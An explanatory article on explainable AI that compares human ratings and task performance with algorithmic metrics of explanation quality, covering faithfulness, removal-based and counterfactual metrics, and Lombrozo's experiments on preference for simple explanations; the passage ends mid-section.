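# How Human Judgements of Explanation Quality Differ from Algorithmic Metrics

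## What does it mean for a person and a metric to disagree about an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. This is difficult largely because a modern machine-learning model may use millions of interacting numbers to turn an input into a decision, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. Researchers therefore build separate algorithms that take a model and one of its decisions and produce an explanation, such as a coloured picture, a few scores or a sentence. Most researchers use a formula to judge whether the explanation is good. A minority ask people for their opinion or set them a task, and the results do not always agree with the formula or with each other.

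### One refused loan, three explanations

A refused loan is the field's standard example. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose model decides on loans from the applicant's age, yearly income and current account balance. The bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act entitles her, in certain circumstances, to a clear and meaningful explanation, which the bank could give in several forms.

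- A **feature attribution** gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the decision. Hers might read: balance −0.30, income −0.08, age +0.02, where a negative number counts towards refusal (the figures are invented). SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used algorithms for computing such scores. For images and text, software usually draws them as a heatmap over the pixels or words.
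- A **counterfactual explanation** shows a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. The bank in the example tells her that she would need a balance of $14,000.
- A **natural-language explanation** is ordinary text. Suppose the bank writes: "We declined your application because your savings are small compared with the sum you asked to borrow." When a language model writes such a text about its own output, researchers call it a self-explanation.

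The counterfactual form comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. An explanation in this form states that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned *p′* if those variables had taken other values while everything else stayed the same. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. This form suits a bank because it describes how the decision depends on outside facts, without requiring the bank to explain the model's inner workings or reveal a trade secret. Wachter and colleagues also caution that the smallest change is not always the most helpful to hear about, because the person may be unable to make it, which matters for any scoring of explanations.

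The forms also give readers different information. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the counterfactual literature, contrasts two answers to a refused mortgage applicant. The first, "CreditScore was too low", explains the refusal, while the second advises her to raise her income by $10,000 or get a new master's degree.

### Metric, rating, performance

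When researchers call one of these explanations "good", they may have any of three measurements in mind.

A metric is a score computed from the explanation, the input and the model, without asking anyone. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) list seven common metrics for counterfactuals, including sparsity, the number of features the counterfactual changes, and proximity, the distance between the original input and the changed one. The bank's counterfactual changes one feature out of three, so it is as sparse as possible. A metric becomes a proxy when researchers use it to stand in for something that people would judge or do. Liedeker and colleagues note that researchers commonly use counterfactual metrics this way but rarely check them against human judgement.

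A rating is a person's stated judgement of the explanation. In the same study, participants looked at a table showing the original case beside the changed one. They answered questions such as whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, on a four-point scale from "Definitely Yes" to "Definitely No".

Performance is how well a person can use the explanation to do a task that has right answers. The most common task is forward simulation, in which the person sees an input and its explanation and predicts what the model decided. The right answer is the model's actual output, even when the model was wrong. In the bank example, people would see a series of applicants and predict which ones got the loan.

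Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 participants wiggly curves, each overlaid with a heatmap, that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. They set how correct the heatmap was by shifting it to cover 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the stretch that determined the class. Participants predicted the AI's class for 20 curves without feedback, then rated five statements about the explanations. Each group of participants therefore had all three measurements: a correctness score, a prediction accuracy and a set of ratings.

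Performance is the least uniform of the three because it depends on the task. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an explanation might help a refused applicant understand the decision, contest it, and change the outcome next time. A test of understanding might ask her to predict the bank's other decisions. To contest the refusal, she would have to spot that it rested on, say, an out-of-date balance. To change the outcome, she would have to choose an action that gets her the loan. One explanation may not serve all three aims equally, so a study that measures one has not measured the others.

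### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the disagreement between metrics and people concerns two properties that are easy to confuse, faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output (some researchers call this correctness or fidelity). Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), clarifies that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

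The bank's letter is plausible but unfaithful. It gives a sensible reason that a human loan officer might well give, but the model takes in age, income and balance and never receives the sum she asked for, so the comparison in the letter cannot have played any part in the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg note that developers commonly produce such texts by training a separate text generator on explanations that people have written. The generator learns what explanations sound like, but nothing in that training ties its text to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg regard the combination of high plausibility and low faithfulness as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

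Researchers can measure plausibility directly by asking people, but they cannot measure faithfulness this way. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, illustrate the problem with heatmaps for a model that has labelled a photograph as a bird. If the highlighted region looks odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the explanation misrepresents a sound model or accurately represents a faulty one. A sensible-looking region does not show that the explanation is faithful either, since an explanation algorithm can produce one for a model that relied on something else.

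The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. A faithfulness score is therefore an estimate, and when it conflicts with what people think or do, either the people or the score may be wrong.

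### Three gaps

"Divergence" between human judgement and metrics can mean a gap between metric and rating, between metric and performance, or between rating and performance. Evidence about one of these gaps is weak evidence about the others.

A metric and a person's rating can disagree in either direction. The applicant might rate the bank's letter highly for being clear and reasonable, while a sound test of faithfulness would give it a low score. But if the model had picked up some quirk in its training data and relied heavily on her being 32, an accurate feature attribution would put age at the top. She would probably find that absurd and rate the explanation badly. Her rating would be a fair reaction to the model, but it wouldn't reliably indicate the quality of the explanation.

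The counterfactual can score well on a metric and still lead a person to perform badly. It changes only one feature, and the model really would have approved her at $14,000. Günther and colleagues consider how she might use it. She works out that a raise to $55,000 would let her save $5,000 a year, so she would have the missing $10,000 at 34. This plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, that a higher income would not hurt, and that being two years older makes no difference. She may also assume that the same advice holds for people much like her. All of this may be true of a simple model. But some common kinds of model, such as random forests (which combine many small decision trees), can have a jagged boundary between approval and refusal, so that increasing a feature further can lead to refusal again. The counterfactual would still be formally correct, but she would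 predict and plan wrongly, because she cannot tell from reading it which kind of model the bank has.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented case of the opposite kind, in which an unfaithful explanation improves people's performance. A system classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its classification is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong, so the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its output. Yet users trust the system more when the highlights look sensible, which is when it is right, and so they make better decisions with its help. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but it shows that an explanation can help people do better without being faithful.

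People's ratings of an explanation can also disagree with their own performance when they use it, even with no formula involved. The applicant could find the $14,000 counterfactual thoroughly satisfying, because it is short and gives her something to do, and still be wrong about whom the bank will lend to. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies with heatmaps on images, cautions that people can perform worse with the explanation method they rate higher. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the correlation between ratings and prediction accuracy, averaged over the four levels of correctness, was .24 at most. A metric that reproduced people's ratings exactly would correlate just as weakly with their performance, and whether ratings or performance should be the standard is in dispute.

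### Why most evaluation involves no people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual vocabulary for these choices. It distinguishes three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

*Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task. For example, doctors might use the explanations to make diagnoses, and the researcher would compare the benefit with that of explanations written by humans. *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can do it at lower cost. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, do a forward simulation, or say what would have to change for the model to decide otherwise. Choosing between explanations is a rating, while the other two tasks measure performance, so a study described as "tested with people" could have measured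 either. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a formal definition, such as sparsity, as a proxy for quality.

The appeal of doing without people is mostly practical. Experiments with human participants take time and money and often need approval from an ethics board, which Doshi-Velez and Kim concede may be beyond a machine-learning researcher's resources. A formula costs little to run and gives researchers something definite to optimise. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks what it stands for. They also sketch how the field might find out which proxies deserve that trust. Researchers would build a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's measured success in the cells, then look for the underlying factors that make a method work for a task. They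 expect this to be expensive because every cell needs its own experiment.

Researchers have not waited for the condition to be met. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics computed without people, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had run one.

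That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search misses user studies that are reported only in a paper's body or described in words outside the search terms. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and others, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated with users. The true share depends on what one counts, but even by the higher figure, a large majority of papers have no such test. The quality of the tests is also a concern. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants for little more than a rating of whether they found the method explainable.

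### Where the question came from

The designer of a metric meant to stand in for human judgement needs some idea of what people look for in an explanation. In his review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about this. He thought the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of what helps a layperson. Miller and others had earlier looked at 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Suh and colleagues report that four of these papers referred to relevant social science and none included empirical testing.

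Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four claims from them about everyday explanation, which covers why a particular thing happened rather than how things of that kind work in general.

He holds that explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and he calls the alternative the foil. His running example is a program that identifies arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled an image a spider and not a beetle, it should mention the eight legs, because beetles have six. It need not list every feature of a spider. The refused applicant may want to know why she was turned down instead of approved, or why she was turned down when a colleague on the same salary was not, and the two questions can have different answers.

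He argues that explanations are also *selected*. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from many, and cognitive biases influence which ones. He also claims that probabilities probably do not matter much to the listener. For example, "applicants with low balances default more often" will not satisfy a listener who has not also been told why. Finally, explanations are *social*. They pass knowledge between people as they interact, and the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes.

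These claims have had wide influence, and Günther and colleagues attribute part of the popularity of counterfactuals to their fit with how people naturally reason about cause and effect. But the research behind these claims is mostly about people explaining things to other people. Miller argues that it carries over to AI because people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the same sort of explanation from them. This argument is reasonable but still needs testing on explanations of AI decisions.

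The claims suggest where metrics and people might disagree. Sparsity reflects the idea that people want few causes, but it doesn't measure whether those causes are the ones they want. The social claim raises a more basic difficulty, because the formulas for sparsity and proximity compare the original case with the altered one and have no term for the reader. An explanation therefore gets the same score whether it goes to the applicant, her lawyer or the engineer who built the model.

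## How do metrics score an explanation?

A metric whose formula doesn't account for the reader needs another standard of quality. Many metrics use the model's behaviour. Software changes the parts of the input that the explanation identifies as important and records the effect on the output. Other metrics compare the explanation with something people prepared beforehand, such as a marked region or a reference text, and some measure only the explanation's form.

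### Removing what the explanation highlights

If a model really relied on the highlighted parts of its input, its output should change once they are gone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two formulas for text. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class when it reads text *x*, and let *r* be the words that the explanation highlights. Then:

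comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

In an invented example, a model reads the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and gives the class "positive" a probability of 0.90. The explanation highlights "acting" and "superb". Without those two words the probability falls to 0.35, and with only those two words it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because the highlighted words alone then nearly reproduce the original output.

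An explanation could do well on both formulas by highlighting the whole text, so the length of the highlight has to be fixed. When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues keep only as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in the same dataset. Alternatively, they remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the drops, which they call the area over the perturbation curve. Comprehensiveness is also unreliable when the evidence is redundant. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing one word may change little because the other remains, even though the model used both.

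*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two curves for scoring image heatmaps. For the deletion curve, software removes pixels from most to least important and plots the model's probability for the class being explained against the fraction removed. With a good heatmap, the probability drops sharply early on, which leaves a small area under the curve. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

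Many researchers call the deletion order "most relevant first", or MoRF, and usually score it by the average drop, so that higher is better. They may also remove the least relevant parts first, which should barely affect the output. The area between the two perturbation curves, or ABPC, combines both orders:

ABPC = (1 / (*L* + 1)) × Σ [*f*(*x* without its *k* least relevant parts) − *f*(*x* without its *k* most relevant parts)], summed over *k* = 0 to *L*

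Here *f* is the model's output and *L* is the number of removal steps.

Deletion and insertion favour different heatmaps, even though they seem to measure the same property. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out heatmaps do better on insertion, because they add useful secondary detail to the canvas, while sharper ones do better on deletion. A researcher who reports only one of the two curves therefore gives one style of heatmap an advantage.

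Some metrics check the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Faithfulness estimation removes each part separately and correlates its attribution with the resulting change in output. Infidelity makes random changes *I* to the input and compares the change in output that the attributions *A* imply with the change that actually occurs:

infidelity = average of [*I* · *A* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*))]²

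Monotonicity is a crude metric. It adds parts of the input back in the order the explanation ranks them, from least to most important, and scores the explanation 1 if the model's output rises at every step and 0 otherwise.

### What to put in the gap

All these metrics remove part of an input, and there are several ways to do it. In the film review, software could delete "acting" and "superb" and join the remaining text, or replace each word with a neutral placeholder. With placeholders, the model can still use the "but" after the complaint about the plot, which suggests that praise follows. If the probability then falls only to 0.60, comprehensiveness drops from 0.55 to 0.30, even though the model, the review and the explanation are the same.

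The choice can also reverse a comparison. Take a second explanation that highlights "but" and "superb":

| Highlighted words | Probability after deletion | Comprehensiveness | Probability with placeholders | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting, superb | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| but, superb | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first explanation wins if the software deletes words, and the second wins if it uses placeholders.

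Petsiuk and colleagues found the same problem with pixels. Adding an oval patch of an image to a plain canvas can lead a classifier to predict a balloon, because the oval edge is itself evidence of one. They therefore start the insertion curve from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant grey, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

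Removal creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. No one would write "The plot is thin but the is", for example. When the probability falls, part of the drop may come from the missing evidence and part from the strangeness of what is left, and the score does not separate them.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, tried to limit this effect for models that read forms, receipts and other documents. They replaced random parts of the inputs with different fillers, at four levels from 10 to 80 per cent, and chose the filler that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every filler removes information, so any extra harm probably comes from unnatural inputs. But a filler may also do little harm because the model can guess what it hides. Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blur for the deletion metric for that reason, and both choices are defensible.

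DeYoung and colleagues mention another remedy, a test called ROAR that retrains the model at each level of removal. Retraining makes the damaged inputs familiar, but the resulting score applies to the retrained models rather than the original model whose decision needed explaining.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that changing these settings could change how the same attribution methods ranked. It compared eight methods on six model architectures and four image datasets, removing either the most or the least relevant parts first.

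### Matching what people marked

Localisation metrics compare a heatmap with a box or outline that people have drawn around the relevant object, so they don't require removing any part of the image. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box, and the metric is the proportion of heatmaps that score a hit. Intersection over union, a finer measure, divides the area shared by the heatmap and the marked region by the total area they cover together.

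Localisation metrics, such as the pointing game, are based on the assumption that a model should use the same part of an image that a person would. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier might recognise a car in a photograph partly from the road, in which case an accurate heatmap would highlight the road and score lower for it. They still ran the pointing game to compare their results with other work, but localisation is better understood as a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

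The equivalent for text is agreement with a human rationale, the part of an input that people marked as the reason for the right answer. ERASER brings together seven datasets with such markings. Its simplest score, token F1, combines precision (the share of highlighted words that people also marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the explanation highlighted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

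If a person marked "acting is superb" in the film review and the explanation highlighted "acting" and "superb", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and token F1 is 0.80. DeYoung and colleagues also compute an F1 over whole spans, which counts a highlighted span as a match only if its intersection over union with a marked span exceeds 0.5. Here each highlighted word covers a third of the marked phrase, so neither matches and the score is 0. In their benchmark results, one model scored 0.322 on token F1 for film reviews and 0.012 on the span version.

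People do not fully agree on rationales either. DeYoung and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, for six datasets, with values from 0.62 to 0.85. They count this as substantial agreement or better, but other annotators would still have produced somewhat different reference rationales.

ERASER also shows that agreement with human rationales and tests that remove words can favour different methods. DeYoung and colleagues scored words with attention (the weights a model uses to combine the words it reads) and with LIME (an algorithm that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs). Attention agreed best with the human rationales on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six. For film reviews, attention led on agreement by 0.417 to 0.280, and LIME led on comprehensiveness by 0.187 to 0.129.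 The contrast is less certain on a dataset of commonsense questions, where random word scores agreed with people almost as well as attention did (0.594 against 0.606).

For natural-language explanations, the reference is usually a human-written text. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts how many of the explanation's word sequences, typically one to four words long, also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the explanation is shorter than the reference. BERTScore can also match different words that have similar meanings. A language model converts each word in both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. The metric then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

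Suppose the reference for the refused loan is "Her balance was too low." The explanation "She had not saved enough" shares no words with it and gets a low BLEU score, while its BERTScore can reflect the related meaning. But "Her balance was too high" shares four of its five words with the reference and means the opposite. Neither metric uses the bank's model, so neither can detect an unfaithful explanation.

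### Scoring a counterfactual

A counterfactual has no highlighted words to remove. Its first test is whether the changed input really gets the other decision from the model, and the remaining metrics describe what kind of change it is. Liedeker and colleagues give formulas for all seven of their metrics. For an original case *x* and a changed case *x′*, sparsity and proximity are:

sparsity = number of features *i* for which *xᵢ* ≠ *x′ᵢ*

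proximity = Σ |*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*|

Lower scores are better on both metrics. The features need a common scale before their differences are added up, because otherwise a one-year difference in age would count as much as a one-dollar difference in income. Liedeker and colleagues rescale continuous features to run from −1 to 1.

In the bank example, suppose that balances range from $0 to $40,000 and incomes from $0 to $200,000. The counterfactual with a $14,000 balance changes one feature, by 0.50 on the common scale. Suppose the model would also approve the applicant with a balance of $9,000 and an income of $55,000. This second counterfactual changes two features, by 0.25 and 0.05, so its proximity is 0.30. The first counterfactual therefore scores better on sparsity, but the second scores better on proximity.

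Two further metrics measure whether the changed case is realistic. Closeness to the data is the average distance from *x′* to its five nearest neighbours in the training data, so a low value means that similar cases exist. The trust score compares distances to classes:

trust score = distance from *x′* to the nearest other class / distance from *x′* to its predicted class

Each distance is an average over the three nearest training cases of that class. If the changed applicant is 0.2 away from approved applicants and 0.5 away from refused ones, her trust score is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Higher scores are better. The assumption is that a good counterfactual describes a typical approved applicant, not one just over the decision boundary. This can conflict with proximity, because the smallest change that flips a decision tends to end close to the boundary.

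The oracle score has a similar purpose. It multiplies the probabilities that the model and a second, separately trained model assign to the new class, so it is high only when both probabilities are high. Diversity measures how independent the changed features are of one another, and is defined only when at least two features have changed.

The seventh metric, completeness, takes the absolute SHAP scores of the most important features and measures what share belongs to the features the counterfactual changes. With the invented attributions for the bank example (balance −0.30, income −0.08, age +0.02), changing only the balance gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Changing income as well gives 0.95. Changing another feature never lowers completeness but always worsens sparsity, so the two metrics conflict on how much an explanation should include.

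### Short and stable explanations

Sparsity has relatives for feature attributions, which researchers call complexity metrics. One counts the features whose share of the total attribution exceeds a threshold. Another uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If *pᵢ* is feature *i*'s share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs, and *K* is the number of features, then:

complexity = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *K*

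The result is 0 when one feature has all the importance and 1 when every feature has the same amount. The bank's attributions, with shares of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, score 0.63. Swapping the scores of balance and age would also give 0.63, although the explanation would then attribute the output to the wrong feature. Most complexity metrics don't run the model, so they cannot detect this error.

Metrics can also fail to capture what makes a picture simple to look at. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 heatmap methods on 20 metrics. Grad-CAM and similar methods scored as significantly more complex than others on the three complexity metrics, although Klein and colleagues thought their heatmaps were more localised and less noisy. Because the formulas treat each pixel separately, a few hundred scattered dots count as simpler than one solid patch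 of a thousand pixels, even if a viewer would take in the patch at a glance.

Stability metrics, also called robustness metrics, measure how much an explanation changes when the input barely does. Maximum sensitivity takes the largest change in the attributions *A* over all inputs *y* within a small distance *d* of *x*:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖*A*(*y*) − *A*(*x*)‖

Software estimates how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly by testing a sample of nearby inputs. A lower score is better, on the assumption that similar cases deserve similar explanations. That assumption is reasonable for a model that behaves smoothly. But an algorithm that drew the same heatmap for every image would score a perfect 0, and where a model's behaviour changes sharply, a faithful explanation has to change too, which worsens its score.

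### Making a ground truth

Metrics can rarely compare an explanation with a correct one, because a dataset can record that a photograph shows a dog but not which pixels a trained network will use to recognise it. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for feature attributions on images and text, groups faithfulness metrics by how they handle this lack of ground truth. Removal metrics do not use a ground truth, while two other kinds of metric construct one.

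One way to construct a ground truth is to take a consensus across models. To compute their PScore, Li and colleagues apply the same attribution algorithm to several well-trained models, average the results, and score each model's explanation by its similarity to the average. This works only if good models rely on much the same evidence. If one model has learned to rely on different evidence, an accurate explanation of that model will differ from the average and get a lower score.

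Researchers create the other kind of ground truth themselves. Li and colleagues painted small patches onto images, reversed the labels of those images and trained models on them. Only the patch can lead a model to the right label, so a faithful heatmap must highlight the patch. This method comes closest to a real answer key, and it can detect useless heatmaps. On one network, random heatmaps scored about 0.08 out of 1, while the three real methods scored 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000. But the test barely distinguishes those three methods from one another. A painted patch is also much simpler than most of the features a network learns from ordinary photographs, so a method that succeeds on patches may not succeed on those features.

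### Do the metrics agree with one another?

These metrics only partly agree on how to rank explanations, which suggests that they don't all measure the same quality. Li and colleagues correlated five faithfulness metrics across combinations of image models and attribution methods. The highest positive correlation was 0.58, between ABPC and the PScore. Infidelity and the PScore correlated at −0.59, which also indicates agreement because lower infidelity is better. MoRF and ABPC correlated at only 0.29, although ABPC's formula includes the most-relevant-first curve. MoRF was almost uncorrelated with both the PScore and infidelity, and the PScore was almost uncorrelated with the planted-patch metric.

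Li and colleagues describe ABPC, infidelity and the PScore as potential alternatives to one another. That is generous, since a correlation of 0.58 means two metrics share about a third of their variation. Li and colleagues also do not expect any single kind of metric to measure faithfulness accurately.

For each heatmap method, Klein and colleagues checked whether the metrics for a given property ranked it more similarly than randomly drawn ranks would. For some methods, including a version of SHAP, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. For four others, they agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27 per cent of cases. The average disagreement was much the same across datasets and model architectures.

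DocXEval's results are more encouraging for some metrics. Saifullah and colleagues applied 13 attribution methods to four models and eight document datasets, and scored the results with 17 metrics. Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other: the area over the perturbation curve, ABPC, faithfulness estimation, a variant of it that removes random groups of features, and sufficiency. A sixth correlated moderately with these five. Monotonicity and infidelity did not correlate with any of the others.

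The two outliers do not seem to measure a separate kind of faithfulness. Monotonicity was 0 most of the time, because a single small dip in the curve fails the test, and infidelity gave nearly the same value to almost every method. A metric that hardly varies cannot correlate with anything, and Saifullah and colleagues consider both unreliable in this setting. Infidelity had agreed with two other metrics in M4, so its usefulness may depend on the model, the data and the kind of random change applied.

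The other five metrics all remove or restore the same groups of features and use the same fillers. Their agreement shows that the formulas give similar results for the same removals, but if those removals are misleading, all five metrics can be wrong together. The shared procedure may also help explain why DocXEval found more agreement than the earlier benchmarks.

It may also have affected which method scored as most faithful. That method was occlusion, which computes its attributions by covering parts of the input with the same fillers that the metrics use and recording the change in output. Resembling the test in this way gives a method an advantage, whatever its other merits. Li and colleagues had noticed a similar overlap in M4 between LIME and the removal metrics.

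Two methods can both score highly and still explain the same model differently. Saifullah and colleagues judged three methods the best across all their criteria and used each to find out what one model relied on to classify scanned documents by type. Attention attributed up to 80 per cent of the most important features to the page image. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one, pointed mainly to the text.

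Such conflicts limit what we can conclude from comparing metrics with human judgements. When two metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, a person who prefers one explanation must differ from one of the rankings. For example, if someone finds "acting, superb" a better explanation of the film review than "but, superb", their preference matches the comprehensiveness ranking if the software deletes words, but not if it inserts placeholders.

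## Do people prefer simpler explanations?

Sparsity and the complexity metrics give better scores to explanations that contain less. William of Ockham, a medieval philosopher, advised against assuming more entities than necessary, and scientists still invoke this principle, known as Ockham's razor, when they choose between theories. Psychologists have found mixed evidence that ordinary people judge explanations this way. People mostly favour explanations with fewer causes when they have to work out which cause is present, as a doctor does, but they often favour explanations with more causes when they judge why a known event happened.

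### Diagnosing an alien

Simplicity is hard to study because simple explanations also tend to be more probable. In an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, people read about Cheryl, who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. But if all four conditions are about equally common, having three at once is much less likely than having one, so people may have preferred the pregnancy explanation because it was more probable, not because it was simpler.

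Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, used invented diseases to separate simplicity from probability. Participants played a doctor on the planet Zorg, whose patient Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. Participants chose the "most satisfying" explanation from six options, which were the three diseases alone and the three possible pairs.

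When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose Tritchet's syndrome. When asked why, 17 per cent of them mentioned simplicity, 39 per cent said one disease was enough, and another 39 per cent thought one disease was more likely than two. That last answer makes sense if the diseases are equally common. If each affects one alien in ten, only one in a hundred has both of the others. To find out whether people value simplicity itself, Lombrozo had to make the simple explanation less likely.

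### When the simple explanation is less likely

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose Tritchet's syndrome affects 5 per cent of aliens, while Morad's disease and Humel infections each affect 30 per cent and occur independently. The share of aliens with both of the common diseases is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Bayes' theorem compares the two explanations once the symptoms are known:

P(simple | symptoms) / P(complex | symptoms) = [P(simple) / P(complex)] × [P(symptoms | simple) / P(symptoms | complex)]

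The first ratio on the right compares the *prior probabilities*, or how common each explanation is before anyone looks at the patient. The second compares the *likelihoods*, or how strongly each explanation predicts the symptoms. Here the diseases always cause their symptoms, so both likelihoods are 1 and only the priors matter. The result is 0.05 / 0.09, or about 0.56, which means the two-disease explanation is nearly twice as likely as the simple one.

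Lombrozo's second experiment gave 144 students problems of this kind. Each student saw one of eight sets of disease frequencies and had to work out the chance of two diseases occurring together. In her third experiment, 108 students saw no numbers and had to learn the frequencies by watching a computer presentation in which 75 aliens were tested for each disease. The table gives the share of students who chose the single disease at the four ratios that both experiments used.

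| Probability of simple explanation : complex explanation | Chose simple, written frequencies | Chose simple, observed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 : 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 : 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 : 10 | 39% | 41% |

People did respond to the frequencies, but even when having two diseases was ten times as likely as having one, about two in five still found the single disease more satisfying. Lombrozo calculated that the students given written frequencies chose as if they initially believed the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In the invented example, this initial belief would raise the simple explanation's weight from 0.05 to 0.20, against 0.09 for the complex one, so about 69 per cent of people would choose the simple explanation even though it is less likely. The two explanations would be equally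 popular only if Morad's disease and Humel infections each affected about 45 per cent of aliens.

Poor arithmetic explains little of this. In the second experiment, 69 per cent of the students solved a separate problem that needed the same kind of multiplication, but they were hardly more likely than the rest to choose the two-disease explanation.

In the third experiment, students who chose the single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was. It affected about 7 per cent of the aliens. When Lombrozo asked afterwards, students who had chosen it at the 1:2 ratio estimated 19 per cent on average, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated 8. At 1:10 the averages were 29 and 10. The difference at 1:10 was not statistically significant by itself, but it was clear when the two conditions were combined. The students made no such error about the other diseases. Some students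 seem to have settled on the simple explanation and then remembered the evidence as more favourable to it.

The preference mostly disappears when people are told the probabilities. In her fourth experiment Lombrozo used a 2:3 ratio and told one group how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Only 17 per cent of this group chose the simple explanation, a single disease, against 61 per cent at the same ratio in the second experiment. She didn't give another group these numbers but asked them for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one, and 46 per cent still chose the single disease. The two groups had only 48 students in total, so their percentages are rough. Still, telling people the probabilities seems to reduce the preference more than asking them to think about probability.

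### Which causes count

Lombrozo measured simplicity by counting causes. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, noticed that her results would look the same if people counted only *root causes*, which are the causes that an explanation does not itself explain by another cause. The two counts can conflict. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight, and consider two explanations, with arrows for "causes":

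- depression → insomnia and poor appetite → tiredness and weight loss
- insomnia and poor appetite, which arose separately → tiredness and weight loss

The explanation that includes depression has three causes, but only one is a root, meaning a cause that is itself unexplained. The explanation without depression has two causes, and both are roots. Someone who wants few causes should prefer the explanation without depression, and someone who wants few unexplained causes should prefer the one with it.

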